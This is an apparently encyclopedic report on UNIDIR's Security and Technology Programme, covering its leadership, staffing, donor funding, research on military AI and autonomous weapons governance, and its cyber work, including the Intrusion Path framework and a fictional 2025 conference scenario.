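# UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme: structure, staff and research

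## Origins, leadership, staff and funding

The Security and Technology Programme (SecTec) is the part of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that studies how new technologies affect international peace and security. Its staff work on cyber security, artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and uncrewed vehicles, according to the programme's web page, *Security and Technology*. They write studies, run conferences, train diplomats and advise governments that negotiate at the UN. UNIDIR launched the programme in January 2019, and by 2025 it was the institute's largest.

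The UN General Assembly created UNIDIR in 1980 to do independent research on disarmament. According to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2018), it is an autonomous institution within the framework of the UN. It has its own statute and chooses its own research, under a Board of Trustees that reviews the work and approves the plans and budget. The members of the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also serve as its trustees. The Director, currently Robin Geiss, reports to the General Assembly every year. The institute is based in Geneva and funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions.

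The programme writes mostly for a few UN bodies. The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee in New York for disarmament and international security. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has a fixed mandate to study or negotiate one subject, and some GGEs admit only a limited number of governments. An open-ended working group (OEWG) is open to every member State. In 2021 a GGE and an OEWG were both working on cyber security between States under the First Committee, and both reached consensus, according to UNIDIR's report to the Assembly, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2022). Another GGE, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the UN's working name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The convention is a treaty that restricts weapons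 with excessive or indiscriminate effects.

### How the programme came about

UNIDIR began research on autonomous weapons in 2013, a year before the parties to that convention opened their own talks. Its cyber work developed separately. UNIDIR produced a "cyber index" in 2013, and from 2016 it ran expert workshops with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The second series started in Singapore in September 2017 and moved to the headquarters of the Organization of American States the following February. UNIDIR also held an annual conference on cyber stability. In 2018 it still grouped both subjects with outer space in its "emerging security issues" portfolio, while armed drones came under "security and society". The whole institute spent only $2.3 million in 2017, and donors had tied 82% of its resources to particular research projects.

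UNIDIR reorganised in response to outside pressure. In his Agenda for Disarmament, published in May 2018, the UN Secretary-General asked UNIDIR to bring governments, companies and scientists together over new technology. After an independent assessment of the institute, he also recommended that it adopt a multi-year research agenda. UNIDIR responded by setting up four programmes. According to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2019), Security and Technology was launched in January 2019. It took over cyber stability, autonomous weapons and drones. Space went to the programme on weapons of mass destruction and later got its own programme.

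Little of the research was new in January 2019, but the new programme structure had a financial purpose. It let a donor support a field of work for several years without choosing a single project or giving money with no conditions. UNIDIR said at the time that a number of States had already committed themselves on those terms. It also expected the programmes to make monitoring and donor reporting cheaper.

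By 2021 Security and Technology was one of UNIDIR's five programmes. Its three streams of work were cyber stability, the military use of AI and autonomy, and other innovations in science and technology. UNIDIR had 36 full-time positions in 2021 and 77 in 2025. Conventional arms was the largest programme in 2019, but the technology programme now has five more posts than it does.

### Who runs it

Giacomo Persi Paoli led the programme until the summer of 2026. He spent 14 years in the Italian Navy, where he was a warfare officer, and earned a doctorate in economics in Rome, according to his official biography, UNIDIR's *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He had worked with the institute before the programme existed. By 2011, when he was a serving naval officer and a visiting fellow in Canada, he had already been lead researcher on a UNIDIR project about marking small arms after manufacture, according to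 CIPS's profile *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He then moved to RAND Europe, which does policy research under contract for governments and international bodies. There he led the research on national security and resilience and headed the Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, according to CSaP's *Dr Giacomo Persi Paoli*.

The biography does not date his return to UNIDIR. UNIDIR advertised the post of head with a deadline of 21 June 2024, and he held it in 2025, so he either won the post in that round or kept it. He was still head on 17 June 2026, when UNIDIR (2026) interviewed him about the launch of its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which now brings together its AI work. By late August he had become a fellow. UNIDIR has not publicly explained the change, and it is unclear where else he may have gone.

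Francesca Bosco took over as acting head. UNIDIR's *Francesca Bosco* gives her title as deputy head of programme and acting head. She was previously chief strategy officer at Protect.NGO, and before that worked at the World Economic Forum and the UN's crime and justice research institute. She has a law degree from Turin. She must have been new to UNIDIR when she took over, because the institute was taking applications for a deputy head until 25 June 2026, and she presumably filled that vacancy.

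UNIDIR then advertised the post of head of the programme, with a deadline of 20 September 2026. The post is now graded P-5, the highest UN professional grade below the director grades, up from P-4 in the 2025 staffing table. Candidates need ten years' experience, compared with seven in the 2024 notice, and fundraising experience, previously desirable, is now required. The duties have shifted away from original research and towards political strategy and advice to senior officials. The head now reports directly to the Director. Under the 2024 notice, the head reported through the Deputy Director, a post that UNIDIR is leaving empty to save money.

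By late November UNIDIR's jobs page no longer listed the post of programme head. UNIDIR was recruiting a researcher and an associate researcher on AI for the programme, both with a deadline of 6 December. A closed vacancy usually means that a selection is under way or finished, but UNIDIR had not announced a permanent head by early December 2026. From public information, Bosco therefore appears to be in charge.

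### Staff and contracts

The programme had 20.5 of the institute's 77 full-time positions in 2025, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). Conventional arms had 15.5 and weapons of mass destruction 10.

| Posts in the programme, 2025 | Type of contract | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Head of programme | UN staff (P-4) | 1 |
| Deputy head | UN staff (P-3) | 1 |
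| Programme management officer | UN staff (P-3) | 1 |
| Finance and budget officer | UN staff (P-3) | 0.5 |
| Team assistant | UN staff (G-4) | 1 |
| Senior researchers | Contractor | 4.5 |
| Researchers | Contractor | 7 |
| Associate researchers | Contractor | 1.5 |
| Project coordinator | Contractor | 1 |
| Programme assistants | Contractor | 2 |

Of the 20.5 posts, 13 are research posts, all held by contractors. The half posts reflect some sharing between programmes. UNIDIR has listed Sarah Grand-Clément under both this programme and conventional arms. The table also leaves out many people who contribute to the programme's work without holding a post: consultants, recent graduates on placements, and fellows, who are mostly outside scholars and practitioners. Across the whole institute, UNIDIR used more than 40 consultants, 24 graduates and 20 fellows in 2025.

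The split between staff and contractors dates from the reform of 2018 and 2019. Until then, researchers worked on UN consultancy contracts, which UNIDIR thought too unattractive to keep good people. It moved them to individual contractor agreements administered by the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which handles contracts and procurement for other parts of the UN. Heads and deputy heads of programmes and people in core institutional jobs received UN staff contracts. The Secretary-General had recommended this model, which lets UNIDIR change the number of researchers as grants come and go. UNOPS agreements also cost less than staff contracts. In 2025, UNIDIR paid UNOPS $378,571 to service 55 of them, about $6,900 each. The contractors get leave similar to that of UN staff, and their agreements allow for relocation costs and Swiss residence permits for their families.

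UNOPS sets the researchers' salaries in US dollars and does not adjust them for exchange rates, but the researchers in Geneva pay their rent in Swiss francs. As the dollar weakened, UNIDIR raised salaries by a small percentage each year from 2023 to 2025. It had budgeted no increase for 2026 when it reported that summer, and it acknowledges that the falling value of the pay makes it harder to keep the best people. It has also frozen new positions, shortened the contracts it offers for vacant posts and begun to reconsider where its staff should live. The head of the programme was already working from New York in 2026. Partners and donors can expect some of the researchers named in a three-year project to leave before it ends, though UNIDIR publishes no turnover figures.

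### Income and spending

UNIDIR took in $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before, and spent $13.6 million. It covered the gap with money carried over from earlier grants and ended the year with $10.6 million. It spent $6.2 million, nearly half of the year's spending, on experts' contracts and fees, and $3.2 million on UN staff salaries.

The UN's regular budget contributes about $786,000 of this. The subvention pays for the Director, one senior administrator, quarterly briefings to the regional groups of States and three events a year outside OECD countries. It doesn't pay for any staff in the Security and Technology Programme. Governments, the European Union and a few companies and foundations supply nearly all the rest, and most of them attach conditions. In 2025, 44% of donor revenue was tightly earmarked (tied to a project) and 49% was softly earmarked (tied to a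 programme). UNIDIR could spend the remaining 7% as it liked. The share tied to projects has fallen from 82% in 2017, although the older figure may use slightly different definitions, and unrestricted money has remained scarce throughout.

The table gives the ten largest donors of 2025 and some others of interest, in US dollars.

| Donor to UNIDIR | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2,026,287 | 3,222,514 |
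| Germany | 1,966,585 | 345,000 |
| Switzerland | 952,639 | 86,110 |
| Norway | 930,462 | 400,000 |
| Italy | 920,408 | 699,301 |
| Canada | 751,949 | 254,368 |
| Spain | 595,556 | – |
| Netherlands | 575,000 | 300,000 |
| Republic of Korea | 453,400 | 424,564 |
| United Kingdom | 388,085 | 191,436 |
| Microsoft | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| France | 201,266 | – |
| United States | 149,589 | 100,000 |
| Russian Federation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
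| China | 20,000 | – |
| Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva | – | 1,200,000 |

The Geneva foundation was the second-largest donor of early 2026, but UNIDIR does not state what its $1.2 million is for. The money may be connected with the Centre of Excellence, which UNIDIR launched in Geneva a few months later, though this is a guess.

UNIDIR's financial outlook is poor. It expects revenue and spending to balance at about $14 million in 2026. For 2027 it projects revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million, a deficit of $4.2 million that would reduce its balance to $6.4 million. The projection is deliberately conservative, and some donors will presumably pledge for 2027 later. But a second deficit of that size would leave only about $2.2 million, roughly the minimum reserve that UNIDIR's own rule requires, and only unearmarked money counts towards that minimum.

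All these figures cover the whole institute, because UNIDIR breaks down its spending by type of cost and not by programme. The programme's share can be roughly estimated from its posts. It has 27% of all posts, and 27% of $13.6 million is about $3.6 million. Leaving out the 11.5 central posts raises the share to 31% and the estimate to $4.3 million, which in effect charges each programme for its portion of the Director's office, communications and administration. Either estimate could be far off, because the calculation assumes that a programme assistant in Geneva costs the same as a head of programme and ignores differences in what the programmes buy. This one runs large conferences, while others pay for field surveys in Nigeria or Iraq. The range of $3.6 to $4.3 million a year is good enough for judging the scale of a proposed grant, but not for much else. UNIDIR also charges 13% on most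 contributions for central support, and 7% on contributions from the EU and UN agencies.

The best public evidence of who funds this programme in particular is an acknowledgement from June 2026. UNIDIR thanked the donors of its technology programme and its Integrated Approaches programme, which works largely on gender, for making possible a training week on AI for women diplomats. It named Microsoft, eight EU member states (Germany, Italy, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Ireland, Malta and Czechia), Switzerland, Norway, Canada and the Republic of Korea. These thirteen donors gave the institute $7.9 million in 2025, but it is unknown how much of that went to technology research. The list also combines the donors of two programmes and is incomplete. It omits the EU, which funds the Watchtower, a project shared between programmes that monitors new technologies with security risks.

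### Whether donors steer the research

UNIDIR needs a donor's agreement for most of what it does, which is a problem for its independence. The Secretary-General, the trustees and the General Assembly all called for a larger subvention before 2018, partly to protect that independence. The Secretary-General also proposed paying the Director's salary from the regular budget, with the stated aim of keeping the leadership independent and impartial.

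UNIDIR's case for its independence from donors rests on its statute and the breadth of its funding. The statute makes it autonomous, and its trustees, whose role is not to represent donors, approve its programme of work. It had 44 donors in 2025, the second-highest number in its history. They came from every region and included all five permanent members of the Security Council for the fourth year running. Because Russia and China help fund the institute, their diplomats cannot easily dismiss its studies as Western products.

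UNIDIR cites the breadth of its donor base, but most of its donors give small amounts. The EU, its member States, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supplied about 82% of contributions in 2025, before refunds. The five permanent members of the Security Council together gave under 8%. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, twice what it received from the country. Cameroon was the only African government to contribute, giving $620. Of the five permanent members, only France appears in the credit line for the technology and Integrated Approaches programmes. None of this makes the research biased.

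There is no public evidence that a donor has changed a finding. Donors are more likely to influence which subjects the programme studies. Because 44% of the money is tied to projects, a question that no wealthy government wants answered may never get a researcher, even if no donor interferes. Programme-level money weakens this effect because the head of the programme can move it between subjects. The shift towards such money since 2017 is probably the best protection the programme has gained.

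Microsoft's $250,000 raises a narrower concern. It was about 2% of contributions in 2025, too little to make UNIDIR dependent on the company. But Microsoft sells cloud and AI services to governments, and UNIDIR has proposed a framework for how industry should behave when it supplies AI to the military, so readers of that kind of work have reason to check the acknowledgements. The same applies to the $6,500 that Protect.NGO gave in early 2026, while UNIDIR was still accepting applications for the deputy's post.

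An assessment in December 2024 concluded that the regular budget should pay for five more positions at UNIDIR, including three heads of programmes, who would then not need to raise their own salaries. Instead, UNIDIR spent 2026 arguing for an exemption from a 20% cut to its subvention. The cut would reduce the subvention to $629,154, less than the combined cost of the Director and the senior administrator in 2025.

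## Research on military AI and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the programme's oldest AI subject. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) condensed the 15 studies UNIDIR had produced since 2013 into a short guide for diplomats in the LAWS talks. Much of it concerns the meaning of "autonomous". Some governments wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons but not partly autonomous ones, which other rules might still cover. Many acknowledged that the line between the two would be hard to draw.

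UNIDIR's researchers distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Autonomy is a system's freedom in how it pursues its goals, and it comes in degrees. Intelligence is the system's ability to work out the best course of action. A program that picks targets very well but only advises an officer has high intelligence and little autonomy. Spazian and colleagues point out that people choose to give machines autonomy, which doesn't arise just because the machines become more intelligent. Governments can therefore regulate that choice even as the technology changes.

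Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrate the differences between automatic, automated and autonomous behaviour with a drone that loses its radio link. The drone starts a countdown, which is an automatic response. If the link is still down when the countdown ends, it flies to a preset area and circles there, which is an automated process. An autonomous drone would choose its own landing site, weighing the distance from people and buildings and the risk of enemy interference.

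The early studies identified three ways to define an autonomous weapon: by its technical features, by the human's role, or by the tasks the system performs alone. Negotiators could combine them by first settling what the human must do, then asking which autonomous tasks would threaten that role, and finally listing the technical features to avoid.

*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 UNIDIR study of data problems by Arthur Holland Michel, examines who is responsible when an autonomous system fails. In battle, such a system will encounter data unlike those it was trained on, and it will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can predict. A commander might escape blame for a particular failure because no one could have foreseen it. But commanders know that all such systems sometimes fail, and that general knowledge might be enough to make them answerable. UNIDIR has described this paradox but has not resolved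 it.

### The table-top exercises

Diplomats had discussed human control over weapons since 2014 without agreeing on what it required in practice. Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR put the question to 198 experts from 75 countries in six regional exercises. Governments nominated some of them and UNIDIR invited the others. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was desirable, and lawyers what was permissible.

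The exercise divided the execution of an attack into five steps, and for each step the experts chose one of four levels of control. Under full direct control, the operator does everything. With a human in the loop, the system performs the task but needs a person to approve specific actions. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a human off the loop, the system acts without supervision.

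The experts chose first in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two States. The scenarios varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether it had people in it, whether the attacker knew its location, and how much the attack endangered civilians and their buildings.

| Step | What happens | What the experts tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Find; fix and track | The system locates the target, identifies it and follows it | Most open to autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop. Lawyers preferred in the loop where civilians were at higher risk. |
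| Target | Final checks on risk, law and rules of engagement | More human involvement where civilians were at higher risk. Lawyers leaned towards full direct control, while the others also accepted in the loop. |
| Engage | The weapon is released, or the attack is called off | Strictest control in most scenarios. Where the target's location was known and the risk to civilians low, views split almost evenly across all four levels. |
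| Assess | Someone or something judges the effect and whether to attack again | Most divided. Technical and legal experts were more cautious than military ones. |

The lawyers accepted lighter control only on the assumption that the operator could always communicate with the weapon. Yet some of the military experts valued autonomy because it lets a weapon keep operating when the enemy has cut communications. Others objected that a commander would then not know what the weapon was doing. One of the main military reasons for autonomy therefore conflicts with the lawyers' assumption, and the exercises did not resolve this conflict.

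Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that weapons that perform every step outside human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because the experts reached no consensus and no scenario produced a clear case for prohibiting or permitting every degree of autonomy. UNIDIR collected the scores to start discussion and did not treat them as statistical data. In their guide from the same year, Spazian and colleagues softened the conclusion with "in all likelihood".

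The sample also has gaps. UNIDIR's published list names 71 of the 75 countries. It includes the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China, Israel or Türkiye, which all make armed drones.

In 2021 the experts expected AI to remain narrow and brittle for the foreseeable future, and the exercise assumed only gradual progress over the next five to ten years. General-purpose AI has advanced much faster than that, so the technical judgement is now the most outdated part of the exercise. The legal and military arguments have held up better because they depend on who is accountable for an attack and on whether an officer would want a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict.

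### A classification of AI risks

The exercises left out decision-support systems, software that helps commanders plan, which have since become a major subject. UNIDIR had touched on such software in a 2019 primer on data, and in 2020 it studied the "grey zone" between AI-enabled weapons and military uses of civilian AI, such as logistics. In 2023 Sarah Grand-Clément looked at how AI could help with 18 military tasks beyond the use of force. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates the wider international debate to 2023. It reports that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine drew policymakers' attention to decision-support systems in 2025.

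In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas, now a senior researcher in the programme, divided the risks of AI across all these uses into those that come from the technology itself and those that it creates for relations between States. She drew on interviews with seven experts, including Helen Toner and Dan Hendrycks, who work on AI policy and safety.

| Group | Risk | Meaning | Examples |
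|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Safety | Systems fail because of inherent limits or poor design | Badly specified goals; brittleness |
| Technology | Cybersecurity | Attackers interfere with how a system learns or acts | Stealing data; corrupting it; blocking access |
| Technology | Human–machine interaction | People misuse or misjudge a system | Trusting its output too readily |
| Global security | Miscalculation | AI distorts decisions to use force or damages relations | Forecasting tools; language models in intelligence work |
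| Global security | Escalation | AI intensifies a conflict, deliberately or not | Nuclear risks; disinformation |
| Global security | Proliferation | AI helps to spread new weapons | Weapons of mass destruction |

The categories overlap in practice. For example, a brittle system can malfunction, and a rival State can mistake the malfunction for an attack. The classification gives negotiators a common vocabulary, but Puscas did not rank the six categories because she wanted governments to set their own priorities.

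### Measures to build confidence

The classification was the first half of a project on confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that States take to avoid misunderstanding. Cold War examples include the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) lists ten possible measures for AI, some with two versions, making 16 options in all. In May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored each option from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. The table shows eight of the options.

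| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military-to-military talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the State reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
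| Create a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a GGE on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable option was a national strategy, which places no obligations on a State in its dealings with rivals. Delegates expected the most impact from agreed principles on specific uses, which could mean that States refrain from using AI for some purposes. Most of the differences between scores are only a few tenths of a point, and all the scores come from a single workshop. Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The low score for a new GGE stands out more, and she suggests that some States feared duplication and that small delegations could not staff another forum.

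### The 2025 road map

In July 2025 the programme drew its AI work together in a policy paper, which it called an "evidence-based road map". *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten steps for governments. Yasmin Afina is now a senior researcher. The paper's other authors include Puscas, Grand-Clément and Shimona Mohan, a researcher who divides her time between this programme and Integrated Approaches.

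The paper cites 18 UNIDIR publications and one outside publication, by Afina and Grand-Clément. It is a good guide to the programme's views, but readers who want a survey of the field will need other sources.

Countries define "military" differently. Some armed forces guard borders or deliver medical supplies, while others only fight. The paper therefore distinguishes four kinds of operation: armed conflict, other operations that use force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. It then groups the uses of AI into command and control, intelligence, advanced autonomy, logistics, training and administration.

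The paper groups the challenges into three categories: technological; security; and legal, policy and ethical. In one of its examples, an intelligence system that lacks information about places where people ordinarily carry weapons may mark those people as threats. In another, a system that passes its tests in the desert may fail in snow, which matters when one ally transfers it to another.

| Level | Step |
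|---|---|
| UN | 1. Set up a UN process on all military uses of AI |
| Regional | 2. Use regional organisations to discuss military AI |
| Regional | 3. Start dialogues between regions |
| National | 4. Write and carry out a strategy on AI in security and defence |
| National | 5. Create governance bodies and review processes |
| National | 6. Adopt transparency and accountability measures |
| National | 7. Improve the quality and governance of data |
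| National | 8. Manage each system from design to disposal |
| National | 9. Train personnel |
| National | 10. Revise doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement |

Step 1 is the most political. The UN process could agree on principles for responsible military AI and later turn them into voluntary norms. It could also develop confidence-building measures, bring in companies and civil society, and train officials. A year earlier, new forums had received some of the lowest scores in Puscas's survey. The General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, had since improved the prospects. Even so, according to SIPRI, the Assembly agreed to a round of informal exchanges for 2026.

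A defence ministry can take the seven national steps without anyone else's consent. It would, for instance, log decisions on AI systems and make commanders answer for those systems as they do for their subordinates (step 6). It would also plan for a human override during operations and for safe disposal afterwards, so that old systems do not reach armed groups (step 8). The paper takes no position on whether autonomous weapons require new law, a central dispute in the LAWS talks.

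The programme's research on escalation covers both the risk and measures to reduce it. Suppose two rival States deploy AI systems that react to each other in microseconds. One system treats a manoeuvre as an attack and responds, the other responds to that, and the crisis grows before either commander can intervene. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the common term "flash war" for this. To address this kind of risk, Puscas proposes, among other measures, regular talks between the two militaries. Officers would work through such scenarios, explain their rules of engagement and take the conclusions back to their own forces. The road map's options include advance notice of certain AI-enabled exercises and a way for States to report accidents and near misses.

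None of these measures makes the machines act more slowly. The talks reduce the danger only if both militaries change something afterwards, for example by requiring human approval before a system near the border returns fire. Delegates nevertheless rated the talks highly for acceptability and impact. The talks require no binding commitment, which probably explains part of their appeal.

### Work with companies

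Companies make much of the AI that armed forces want, but they do not negotiate at the UN. In March 2024 UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, to bring companies together with officials, academics and civil society. Participants at the first meeting chose six themes: knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, life-cycle management, and "addressing destabilization". Afina and Persi Paoli developed these themes in a UNIDIR policy brief, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024). UNIDIR (2026) also organised the agenda of its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics mainly around them.

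RAISE's main strength is that its members come from rival countries. They include officials from the Kenyan and Singaporean defence ministries and the Dutch foreign ministry, an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, two scholars at Chinese institutions and one from Russia's Diplomatic Academy. UNIDIR's membership list for RAISE has 26 names, and other members have chosen not to be listed. The list still gives Persi Paoli as head of the programme, so it may be out of date in other respects.

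Industry is less well represented. Six of the 26 are affiliated with companies, two with Microsoft and one each with Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defence business, Cassi AI and Advai. Nobody on the public list works for OpenAI, Google or Palantir, which have all sold AI to armed forces.

In February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) launched a framework for responsible industry behaviour on military AI at the REAIM summit in Spain. UNIDIR (2026) announced it as a set of "practical and actionable" voluntary guidelines. At the launch, the framework had no published clauses and UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes principles and guidelines that companies, governments and civil society have yet to write together.

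UNIDIR's plan is for the clauses to set a common baseline for companies' design choices, data practices, testing, and maintenance after a system enters service. Governments could also use this baseline when they buy AI. The drafters intend to build on international law and the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Before the launch, companies privately discussed routes to misuse and gaps in assurance with UNIDIR and OHCHR. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, all of which have people in RAISE; the others are anonymous.

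Voluntary norms for industry may replace binding rules. A company that has signed a code can tell legislators that the problem is being handled, and a government that dislikes treaties can point to the code too. States have made a similar objection to voluntary measures between governments. Puscas cites a proposal on autonomous weapons in which ten delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, insisted that confidence-building measures must not substitute for a treaty. Pakistan argued in 2023 that such measures complement binding rules and cannot replace them.

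The United Kingdom replied that year that a treaty could not adequately meet the need to reduce risk. It said that voluntary measures would not rule out a treaty, and that States would still need such measures to put one into practice. The road map similarly argues for voluntary norms between States, because they leave room for binding rules on particular uses and could keep negotiations on those rules focused.

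Both replies show that voluntary norms and treaties are compatible, which the critics mostly accept. The critics worry that governments may not bother with a treaty once they have something easier. For companies, procurement offers a better answer. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that it remains unclear how international law could hold a company liable, and that governments and experts are looking at contract law as one route. The framework's principles will bind suppliers if defence ministries write them into their contracts, but otherwise the critics will have a strong case. Microsoft's part in drafting the framework also adds to the concern about its funding of the programme.

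### The Centre of Excellence

Since June 2026, UNIDIR has carried out all this work under its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Persi Paoli explained the centre's three pillars in UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). "Knowledge" is research on new risks and trends, "Dialogue" brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society, and "Action" covers training, guidance and tools that help governments apply agreed principles.

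The Centre's first research priorities are agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), proliferation, and the effects of AI in other fields, from cyber security to biosecurity. The Centre also plans more work with industry, guidance for national strategies on AI and defence, and a lexicon of AI security terms. Afina had already drafted guidelines for national strategies in 2024. The lexicon would help with the lack of agreed terms, which delegates at Puscas's workshop saw as an obstacle to further measures.

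UNIDIR manages the Centre itself. An advisory council gives expert input, and a forum is open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society. UNIDIR's *Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security* named no council members in November 2026, so outsiders could not yet judge how independent or expert the council was.

The same page listed a team of eight, all from the Security and Technology Programme. Besides Bosco, Afina, Puscas and Mohan, the team included senior researcher Bassant Hassib, a research assistant, a recent graduate and a fellow. In the summer, UNIDIR advertised for another senior researcher, whose duties included doing research for the Centre, helping with the programme's other work and helping the head of programme raise money. For now, the Centre is the programme's AI team under a new name, with the addition of a council and a forum.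 A donor to both may want to ask whether the two grants would pay for the same people.

The programme also maintains the AI, Peace and Security Portal (formerly the AI Policy Portal), an online reference tool where users can look up individual States' policies on AI.

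## Research on cyber security and other new technologies

The programme's cyber researchers study how States should behave in cyberspace, how international law applies there, and how governments can protect infrastructure that several countries share. UN documents call the field information and communications technology (ICT) security. Much of the research refers to the UN's framework for responsible State behaviour, which combines 11 voluntary norms with international law, confidence-building measures and help for States that lack expertise. One norm concerns the security of supply chains, and another concerns the responsible reporting of software flaws.

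Most of the team contributed to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a history of the UN's 2021–2025 working group on ICT security. The table gives the subject each researcher covered in the book and their latest known job title.

| Name | Latest known title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Samuele Dominioni | Senior researcher (June 2026) | Confidence-building measures |
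| Andraz Kastelic | Senior researcher and coordinator of the International Cyber Resilience workstream (July 2026) | Norms |
| Moliehi Makumane | Researcher (undated) | Capacity-building |
| Pavel Mráz | Researcher (May 2025) | The new permanent UN forum |
| Lenka Filipová | Coordinator (May 2025) | The new permanent UN forum |
| Dominique Steinbrecher | Researcher (May 2025) | International law |
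| Andrea Gronke | Deputy head of programme for cyber (May 2025) | International law |

The titles from 2025 may be out of date, particularly Gronke's, now that Bosco is deputy head.

### The Intrusion Path

Diplomats who discuss cyber incidents often lack a shared vocabulary. UNIDIR's *Taxonomy of Malicious ICT Incidents* (2023) notes that some States object even to the terms "cyber attack" and "threat actor". UNIDIR blamed the complex language of engineers and the simplistic language of the media in its launch text for a new framework, quoted in Greenberg's *UN Introduces New Cyber-attack Assessment Framework*.

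Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024) first set out the framework in a brief on AI and cyber security, under the name "ICT Intrusion Path". UNIDIR launched it separately in May 2025 as the UNIDIR Intrusion Path, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Launches New Cyber-Attack Assessment Framework*. It simplifies Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, two models that security professionals already use to describe the stages of an intrusion. The Intrusion Path sorts those stages by where they happen relative to the network perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's systems and the rest of the internet.

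| Layer | What the intruder does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the perimeter | Studies the target through public sources and criminal forums; finds a flaw; prepares malware | Follows reports of new flaws and threats; looks for signs of reconnaissance |
| On the perimeter | Delivers the malware, for example by email or through a supplier; exploits the flaw; secures continued access | Filters traffic and email; checks identities; scans for flaws and fixes them |
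| Inside the perimeter | Takes control of systems remotely; steals, alters or blocks data | Detects the intrusion; disconnects devices; shuts down compromised accounts |

The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 illustrates how the layers work. Outside the perimeter, the attackers combined a program that encrypts files with EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in how Windows computers communicate over a network. Microsoft had already issued a patch, so an organisation that followed security notices could have fixed the flaw. On the perimeter, the malware entered through computers that were still unpatched. Inside, it encrypted their data, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines. It also had a kill switch that stopped it if it could contact a particular web address.

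Will Smart, a former chief information officer of Britain's National Health Service, described the damage at UNIDIR's 2025 Cyber Stability Conference. *2025 Cyber Stability Conference* (Rafiq, 2026) reports that the ransomware reached more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries within hours. It disrupted 80 of 236 hospital trusts and 595 general practices, forced the cancellation of over 6,900 appointments and cost about £92 million.

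WannaCry also shows a limit of the framework. The malware spread by itself, and every computer it infected became a source of attacks on others, so the second and third layers were hard to separate. The framework works better for slower intrusions, in which people choose a target and work their way in. It also does not address who was responsible for an attack or what the victim may lawfully do in response, which are often the questions that matter most to diplomats.

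Persi Paoli and Dominioni called their 2024 brief a "living document", and its part on AI now needs an update. They judged that AI helped intruders most outside the perimeter and least inside it, partly because malware would have to carry a whole AI model, which firewalls would probably catch. But an intruder can run the model elsewhere and send its commands through the connection that the malware has opened, and AI agents have become much more capable since 2024.

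### The 2025 conference scenario

At the conference, held in Geneva on 12 May 2025, UNIDIR applied the framework to a fictional disaster in Dystopia, a region of six States that depend on a few cloud providers and share power grids and waterways. The scenario began at the end, after blackouts had crippled hospitals and a mid-air collision had grounded air travel, and then went back sixty days.

Outside the perimeter, a security researcher told the cyber agency of one State, Ursa, about a previously unknown flaw at a cloud provider in neighbouring Malin. Ursa had no policy for such reports, its institutions disagreed, and nobody warned the provider. Details of the flaw leaked, and attackers bought them on the dark web and broke into the provider's network. On the perimeter, they disguised malware as a software update, which the provider unknowingly distributed. The attackers had already acted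 by the time the researcher went directly to the provider and it issued a patch.

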